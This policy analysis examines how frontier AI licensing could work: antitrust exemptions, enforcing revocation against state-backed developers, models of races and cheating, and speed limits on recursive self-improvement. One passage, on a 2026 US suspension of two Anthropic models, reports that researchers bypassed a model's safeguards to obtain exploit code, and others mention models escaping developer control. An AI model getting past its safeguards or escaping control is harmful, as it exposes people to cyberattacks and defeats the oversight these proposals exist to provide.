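Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's top lobbyist said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

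American officials mostly agree with OpenAI on that. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement that usually allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement is a good precedent for sharing a way to break a model's safeguards, but not for agreeing on when to release the next model. The antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption and favored new guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and the experts are unnamed, but their preference matches what the officials have said. Guidance would help with government lawsuits but could not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' case.

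In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Companies could agree to delay or limit AI training, testing or release if they did so almost entirely to reduce serious security risks and notified the Justice Department first. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith. The attorney general could still ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

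The bill has some weaknesses. It requires notice but not approval, and it sets no time limit on a slowdown. It explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts when companies exchange information, but not when they agree to slow down, though the test of purpose should rule out most abuses. It would also keep the notices secret, so a start-up harmed by an agreement might never see how the companies justified it.

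An American antitrust exemption would not protect the companies elsewhere. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks EU law may permit carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they don't obstruct newcomers. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the cartel.) AI licensees could similarly agree not to exceed the minimum safety standards in their licenses.

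Licensing can solve much of the antitrust problem if regulators, not companies, decide when to slow down. As Felstead explains, obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. An international regime would need such a law in each member country, since an international committee's recommendation might not protect companies that acted on it together. Votes on thresholds should also be left to governments, because licensees who voted on when everyone had to pause would be making much the same agreement that antitrust law forbids.

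### Which remedies would work

Reserving licenses for newcomers makes sense only if the number of licenses is capped. Britain reserved a mobile phone license for a newcomer in 2000, and the network built with it, Three, competed for more than 20 years before merging with Vodafone's British business in 2025. A reserved AI license would be worth little without chips, so governments would have to set aside compute as well. It would be simpler not to cap the number of licenses.

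Independent assessors are the best-supported remedy for capture. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories instead of letting them choose and pay their own. These auditors were paid from a central fund and spot-checked. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic has proposed assigning AI assessors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. A licensing body could also pay the assessors from fees on all licensees.

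The people who set the standards need protection too. Rasser recommends fixed terms for an agency's leaders, secure funding and written findings. A waiting period before they could work for a licensee would also help, but it might discourage good candidates because developers pay far more than governments.

Price controls would be a poor remedy. The licensing body would have to set a fair price for a product that changes every few months, and licensees would have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Access duties are more promising if they apply to safety tools. The body could require a licensee that developed a good test for dangerous abilities to share it at cost, so that a newcomer would not have to spend millions developing its own. A duty to sell the models themselves to everyone would make distillation easier and could put dangerous abilities in the wrong hands.

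Licenses should expire, and holders should not be able to sell them. New York taxi owners borrowed heavily to buy their licenses, which gave them a strong reason to oppose issuing more. An AI developer that had paid billions for a license would likewise lobby against new competitors. Expiry does little if the licensing body renews every license automatically.

The licensing body should publish its reasons for each refusal, how long applicants waited, who attended standards meetings and how each member voted, so that outsiders can spot favoritism. It should be more careful with compute records and release plans, which could help license holders collude. In Denmark, concrete prices rose after the competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged. The licensing body could publish compute figures a year late, when they would still help outsiders check its work but would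 be of little use to a cartel.

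## Revoking the license of a state-backed developer

A state-backed developer that lost its license might carry on with its government's help, whereas a start-up that rented its chips would probably have to stop work within days. Revocation therefore has to include measures to enforce it, and the developer's own government controls most of them.

### From a warning to the loss of chips

A licensing body that could only cancel licenses would seldom do it, because most breaches are too small to justify closing a company. It would need milder penalties to use first.

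| Step | What happens to the licensee | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It gets written notice of the breach and a deadline | Licensing body |
| Corrective order | It must fix the fault and prove that the fix works | National regulator |
| Suspended release | It must hold back a new model or withdraw one already on sale | National regulator; other countries can block sales in their own markets |
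| Suspended training | It must stop its frontier training runs | National regulator |
| Loss of chips or markets | Suppliers stop deliveries and other countries ban its products | Other countries |

Suppose inspectors find that a licensee's test agents can reach the internet. A warning might be enough if the licensee cuts the connection that day. If it doesn't, the regulator could order it to, and then hold back its next release until inspectors had checked the repair. If a state-backed developer's government refused to give these orders, other countries would have to go straight to revoking the license.

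The regulator should skip steps for some breaches. If each of the five steps took 30 days, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in those 150 days, enough to finish the training run that inspectors wanted to stop. For urgent threats in the United States, Rasser proposes a 72-hour review followed by a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published or filed a written decision, based on independent checks, within 30 days. For a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards, he thinks a patch and monitoring could be enough.

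### When other countries would act

The threat to revoke a license is credible only if outsiders can see the breach and the accused state can't veto the decision. The penalty also has to remain large after any government aid. If a developer loses $10 billion in foreign sales and its government gives it $8 billion, its net loss is only $2 billion.

Finally, the countries that impose the penalty must lose less by acting than by tolerating the breach. For each of them:

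cost of acting < share of the harm prevented × expected harm to that country

The downsides of acting include retaliation by the developer's government and the trouble of switching to another company's models. The expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do in the enforcing country. The figures below are invented and apply to each enforcing country separately.

| | Small licensee, one country acts | National champion, one country acts | National champion, ten countries act |
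|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching models | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of retaliation | None | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Share of harm prevented | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Comparison | 0.1 < 0.8 | 20 > 0.4 | 3.5 > 2.4 |
| Does the country act? | Yes | No | No |

Even one country can do a lot to stop the small licensee, because it rents its chips abroad. The state-backed developer owns its chips and has a large home market, so a country acting alone would lose $20 billion to prevent $0.4 billion in harm. Ten countries acting together could share the retaliation, help one another switch, and include the main chip suppliers, but each would still lose more than the harm it prevented.

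The $4 billion of expected harm from the champion comes from a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each country $200 billion. If the chance were 3%, each of the ten countries would prevent $3.6 billion in expected harm at a cost of $3.5 billion, so acting would be worthwhile. The champion's government would argue for 2%, and current tests of AI models are not nearly good enough to settle the argument.

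Countries might act sooner if they expected that tolerating violations would encourage other developers to cheat. But retaliation would start at once and a disaster might never happen, so an elected government could easily decide to wait.

### The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models

The US action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the closest any government has come to revoking a frontier AI license. It began ten days after President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the head of the National Security Agency would use to identify "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly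 does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organizations working on cyber defense.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

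News reports based on copies of the same letter differ about Lutnick's reasons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both could be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it.

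The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same code, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

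Nobody had published a standard that Fable 5 had failed to meet. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get the restrictions lifted, and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The problem also affected OpenAI, which had limited a release at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that the United States now had a de facto licensing system whose requirements even the administration did not know.

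The government's later review process also remained secret. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that advocacy groups asked for its terms and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations on a list he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

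Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

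### What the shutdown says about revocation

A government can evidently stop a powerful domestic company very quickly. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, obeyed the same evening. The penalty was also expensive. Hyperdimensional explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day penalty takes up 15% of it.

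The government went almost straight to the third step, suspended release. Officials say Anthropic failed to take the jailbreak concerns seriously, while Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. A corrective order could have required the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it until the classifier was ready.

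The legal basis was uncertain too. According to an expert consulted by Reuters, Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law that the department had never used before. Other experts doubted that the law covered the models, because foreign customers use them remotely and nothing is exported. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to challenge the order. Under an international regime, each country would need a law that clearly let its regulator suspend a model, or a court might reverse the suspension.

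The case is weak evidence that the United States would punish a company it wanted to protect. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government acted for its own reasons, against foreign users, and gave American organizations access first. An international body might instead ask it to shut down a favored company for endangering people in Brazil. The Economist editorial republished by Mint says it is hard to imagine Trump giving up the power that comes from controlling frontier models.

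### Anthropic's plan to let a judge decide

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on a Politico report, describes a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October that would make such an order much harder to issue. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

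Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 by letter under this bill. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, he would probably also have lost in court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds are high and that a company the bill would regulate wrote them. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading developers recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge could act on a risk before anyone was hurt, but the department would need strong evidence that a disaster was imminent.

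Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend development. Anthropic's earlier proposals also included milder penalties, such as fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. These fines would be useful for breaches far below the billion-dollar threshold.

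A court could make it easier for a government to punish a company it backs, because ministers could blame the judge. But under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department can bring the case, so the government could protect the company by doing nothing. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the department to go to court whenever international auditors reported a serious breach.

### Iran and the reversed veto

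Enforcement through the IAEA and the UN Security Council can take years. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation.

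Iran had a few hundred centrifuges installed by then and about 19,000 by 2013. In 2015 it agreed to cut back, after much tougher American and European sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports.

The 2015 agreement came with an unusual procedure, known as "snapback", for restoring the UN sanctions. Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. Under snapback, once a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes.

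Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the process began. Russia and China said the move had no legal force, and China went on buying most of Iran's exported oil. Snapback had kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it did not make countries enforce them if they preferred to trade.

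Meanwhile, inspectors had lost much of their access. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. Iran agreed to a plan for resuming inspections in September but dropped it in November. By then the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% for five months. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Penalties on an AI developer could likewise lead its government to expel the inspectors, and the licensing body would then lose information about the developer it was most worried about.

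An AI treaty could still copy the reversed veto in the Iran nuclear deal. If auditors found a serious breach, chip deliveries would stop after 30 days unless most members voted to continue them. The developer's government would need a majority to prevent the cutoff and could not block it alone. This would work better than the sanctions on Iran if the few countries that supply advanced chips all took part, because buyers would have no other source.

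### North Korea and Russian sport

A government can also leave the treaty before anyone punishes it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had given almost all of the notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

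The International Atomic Energy Agency referred North Korea's case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By then, North Korea had extracted plutonium from fuel rods that inspectors had monitored until they had to leave.

In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from a buyer that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could include a similar rule for chips, and suppliers could stop deliveries on the day a country gave notice of withdrawal. But a government willing to break a treaty would probably also refuse to return the chips.

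The World Anti-Doping Agency's treatment of Russia resembled the revocation of a license. In November 2015 the agency declared that Russia's national anti-doping body no longer complied with its rules. It reinstated the body in 2018 on the condition that Russia hand over data from a Moscow laboratory. Some of the data had been deleted or altered before investigators copied it. The agency imposed four years of penalties, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two.

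Russia could not veto either decision, but the penalties did not hurt its results much. Its athletes could not compete under their flag at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, yet they won 71 medals, the third-highest total. An AI equivalent would be revoking a developer's license but letting it sell the same models under another name.

The governing body for track and field was stricter. It had suspended Russia's athletics federation in 2015, and only ten Russians competed in its events in Tokyo. In July 2020 it threatened to expel the federation, and within weeks Russia's sports ministry paid more than $6 million in fines and costs. The governing body could hold other competitions without Russia and had no trade to lose, so it risked very little by enforcing its rules. Countries whose businesses relied on a Chinese or American model would have much more to lose from revoking its developer's license.

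### What a developer keeps

A developer that lost its license would still have its trained models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a copy fits on a consumer drive. Inspectors could watch the developer delete the official copy without knowing how many others there were. If the developer had already published the model, revoking the license would not take it back from people who had downloaded it.

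The researchers would also remember how they had trained the model. Their government could move them to a state laboratory the next day. Foreign countries would have no power to arrest them or forbid them to work, and doing so would be unjust. The developer's existing chips would keep working too, so a ban on new ones would put it at a disadvantage only as competitors bought better hardware. If the competitors' total compute doubled every six months, a developer that had started level with them would have a quarter of their compute after a year.

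Leasing the chips would not necessarily help. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back the aircraft they had rented to Russian airlines. The Russian government let the airlines register the planes in Russia, and they kept more than 400, worth about $10 billion. The airlines have since kept many of them flying with parts imported through other countries or stripped from grounded planes. A company that leased chips to a developer in a hostile country would have much the same problem. If the developer used a data center abroad, the operator could cut off its access.

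### Chips that need renewing

A chip could instead have its own license that expired unless renewed. The chip would contain a secure clock or a counter of its operations, and a key for checking digital signatures. Every few weeks, the licensing body would send it a signed code that let it run for another period. If no valid code arrived, the chip would slow down or stop without anyone having to enter the building.

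The length of the license determines how much a developer could do after revocation. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips can reach the EU's compute threshold in just under three days, so licenses would have to be shorter than that to keep it below the threshold. But with licenses that short, a technical failure or a hacked server at the licensing body could stop data centers around the world within days, including ones that run hospitals' software.

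Renewable licenses could make action worthwhile for the ten countries that were unwilling to act against the national champion. If the licenses raised the share of harm prevented from 60% to 90%, each country would prevent $3.6 billion in harm at a cost of $3.5 billion. Refusing to renew a license may also be politically easier than imposing a new penalty.

The government backing the developer would have a strong reason to attack the locks on the developer's chips. It could try to steal the signing key or open the chips in a military laboratory, and the locks might not withstand that. Chips sold before the locks existed would not have them.

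Many governments would also refuse to buy hardware that foreigners can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring chips to reveal their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. The Anthropic shutdown has made the fear of being cut off more reasonable, because it showed that the United States can suddenly cut off foreign customers without publishing its reasons.

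Governments sometimes accept this kind of dependence. Several European countries fly American F-35 fighter jets, which need American spare parts and software updates. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, politicians in some of those countries asked whether the United States could ground their planes, but most of the countries kept their orders because no European jet offered the same abilities. Countries with no good alternative to American chips might accept similar dependence, especially if a chip stopped only when several governments withheld approval after a published finding. China has a worse alternative in Huawei's chips.

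The United States would have the least reason to accept such a lock at home. It can already order its own companies to stop, so the only new effect would be to let other countries stop them too.

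## Whether several licensed developers would still race

Developers could obey every condition of their licenses and still race. Suppose three licensees sell coding assistants. One halves its price, another releases a model that makes fewer mistakes, and the third cuts its safety tests from six weeks to two to release its model first. Lower prices and better models are ordinary competition that benefits customers. Shorter tests may also win customers, but they put everyone at risk, including people who never use the product.

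A license could require at least four weeks of tests, and all three developers might then test for exactly four weeks. None of them would have to slow its research, so they could still develop a dangerous ability before anyone had learned to control it. To restrain a race, a licensing regime needs a rule about risk and probably another about speed, but it need not regulate prices or quality.

Developers already adjust their safety standards to what their rivals do. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every frontier developer needed a license, no competitor could lawfully do that, and OpenAI would lose this reason for lowering its standards.

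### What makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

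A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Each extra win is worth *e* × *s*, where *s* is the safety level the teams have in common. But the team also gives up *x* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), so:

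risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(*n* × *e*)

If μ is at least the number of teams (*n*) times their hostility to one another (*e*), every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. Below that point, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. Halving the hostility helps as much as halving the number of teams, which is a reason to give rivals a share in one another's success.

If everyone knows every capability, only the gap between the two most capable teams matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe than the leader by more than that gap. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of gap/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake. With μ = 1, the average risk of disaster is:

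| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing each other's progress makes the race between developers more dangerous, because two teams that know they are almost level will cut their safety precautions to almost nothing. A licensing body should therefore be careful about telling licensees how close their rivals are.

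Adding a team can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and μ = 1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk when hostility is below one-seventh. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more precautions. But hostility between rival governments and companies is probably well above one-seventh.

A license would add a minimum safety level to the model. If every team had to choose at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, no matter how many teams there were or how much they disliked one another. The teams would all give up the same amount of speed, so the most capable one would still win. This is a strong argument that several licensees could compete safely, but only if regulators can measure safety and nobody cheats. The model also has a single race with a single winner, so teams have no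 reputation to protect and no next round to consider.

### When cheating pays

A licensee that cares only about its own gains and losses will obey a rule if:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose cheating is worth 10, inspectors have a 0.5 chance of detecting it, and governments have a 0.5 chance of punishing it once they know. Multiplied together, the two chances come to 0.25, so the penalty must exceed 40. The penalty needed grows in proportion to the prize for being first:

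| Gain from cheating | Penalty needed if both chances are 0.5 | If both chances rise to 0.9 | If the chance of punishment falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| 50 | 200 | 62 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 309 | 5,000 |

However, a government can't take more from a company than the company has. If the whole company is worth 300, the threat of closure would deter it from cheating for a prize of 50, but not for a prize of 250, even with much better inspection and enforcement.

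Regulators could deter cheating with smaller penalties if they could also confiscate the cheater's gains. With a gain of 10 and both chances at 0.5, the penalty would then only have to exceed 30. A court can confiscate profits, but not what the developer's researchers learned about training a better model.

A bigger prize can also make punishment less likely. A government has more reason to protect a developer that is about to give it a decisive military or economic advantage, and other countries may be more afraid to act. If the gain rises from 10 to 50 while the chance of punishment falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the necessary penalty rises from 40 to 1,000.

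*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, from the American research organization RAND, adds detection and punishment to a model of a race between two states. Each government first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but only detection deters a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

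Punishment takes time, and RAND finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears to get closer. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10, rivals take six months to discover it, and their response then imposes a penalty of 1 a month until AGI arrives. If AGI is 24 months away, the total penalty is 18, which outweighs the gain, but if AGI is 12 months away, the penalty is only 6 and the cheater comes out ahead. A regime could therefore work well for years and fail in the last few months, when a race would be most dangerous.

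RAND suggests making how states are treated after AGI depend on how they behaved before it. For example, a treaty could promise compliant countries a share of the profits and give cheaters nothing. That might deter a country that expected to come second from cheating, but a country that expected to have AGI to itself might not need anybody else's profits.

RAND also recommends domestic licensing, compute registries and audits as a matter of national security. A government that can't see what its own developers are doing has no way to prove that they are holding back. Each side has to be able to see what the other is doing, so whether restraint is possible depends on the side that finds transparency more burdensome. The other side might therefore gain by helping to pay for its rival's monitoring.

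### Whether restraint is rational for the United States and China

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether this is true depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example of an arms race that is a prisoner's dilemma. Building nuclear weapons costs a country 1 unit, and if only one country has them, it can take 2 units from the other. If its rival doesn't build, a country gains 1 by building and nothing by not building. If its rival does build, building cuts its loss from 2 to 1. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build, although both would be better off if neither did.

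In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and otherwise the rabbit. Babic and Wong (2026) think that competition between the United States and China over AI resembles a stag hunt. In their comparison, the stag includes preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

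The danger of AI can turn a race between two countries from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. If both countries hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Value of racing alone | Value to each if both race | Kind of game | How sure a country must be that the other will hold back |
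|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing pays even if it is certain |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | Stag hunt | More than 71% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.25 | Stag hunt | More than 26% |

With these figures and no penalty, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 40%, and there is little sign that either does. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. A government that considered only that part of his argument would have more reason to race.

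Even when the danger is great enough, each government needs confidence in the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could replace trust. This fits the example, where racing alone is worth 2 more than holding back together when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. An expected penalty of more than 2 would remove that advantage. If the chances of detection and punishment are both 0.5, the penalty itself would have to be more than 8.

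The example also gives both countries an equal share of the benefits of holding back. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) says China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If restraint preserved the American lead and was worth only 3 to China, China would still do better by racing alone at a 50% chance of catastrophe. This is another reason why an agreement should license Chinese developers on the same terms as American ones.

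Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is much less hopeful than Martin and Kelly. In his basic model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other instead. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Restraint can therefore be rational for both, but mainly if they already fear the technology more than each other.

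### Rules that limit speed

The most detailed recent proposal from inside the industry for slowing the race is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November by the head of Anthropic. The essay calls for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. A developer that finished a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

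The essay also calls for risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, and a power to stop developers whose safety falls behind their models' abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait. During the wait, it may use a new model for safety and security research if it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Anthropic has also moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, but is continuing smaller research projects.

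The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, researchers would do 120 days' worth of unassisted work during a 60-day wait, instead of 180. Once they were allowed to use the new model, they could make up the difference in 20 days, so the wait would set them back by 20 days. The delays from several generations of models would add up, though.

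*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the total effect of a waiting period on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It finds that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training at only two or three days. These estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain. But even the longest estimated delay is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

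A required wait before licensees could use a new model for research would probably not change which developer was ahead. If one licensee finished a model 50 days before another, it could start using that model for research 50 days earlier. But each improvement would take longer to produce the next, so a small lead would grow more slowly and licensees would have less to gain from rushing. Inspectors would also have time to examine a model before the licensee used it to develop the next one.

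AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait. Only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or assist with it. Developers could sell a new model to the public during those nine months, so outsiders would probably use it before it helped with research inside the company. The rule would have the most effect if AI were improving itself very quickly. If AI were less useful for research, the rule would burden developers little, so even skeptics might accept it.

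The AI Futures Project regards this as one of several options. Governments could begin by temporarily pausing improvements to frontier models, and enforce the pause by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve customers. They could then either adopt the nine-month rule or set minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. Developers would have to publish nearly all of that research, so they would gain little by disguising other work as safety research.

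AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company might have to keep it below 1% a month. The group calls this limit enormously high. Three companies at the limit would together create about a 40% chance of catastrophe over 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The limit reflects how dangerous the group thinks an unregulated race would be, since it estimates a 75% risk at full speed in the same example. A licensing body that adopted such a limit would also depend on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably.

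A nine-month rule would be easier to check, but inspectors would still have to decide what counted as AI research. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a slow database, the answer might help a customer's website or speed up the next training run. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could learn to make these distinctions. It would like exceptions for tests, monitoring and safety research, unless the exceptions made the rule too easy to get around.

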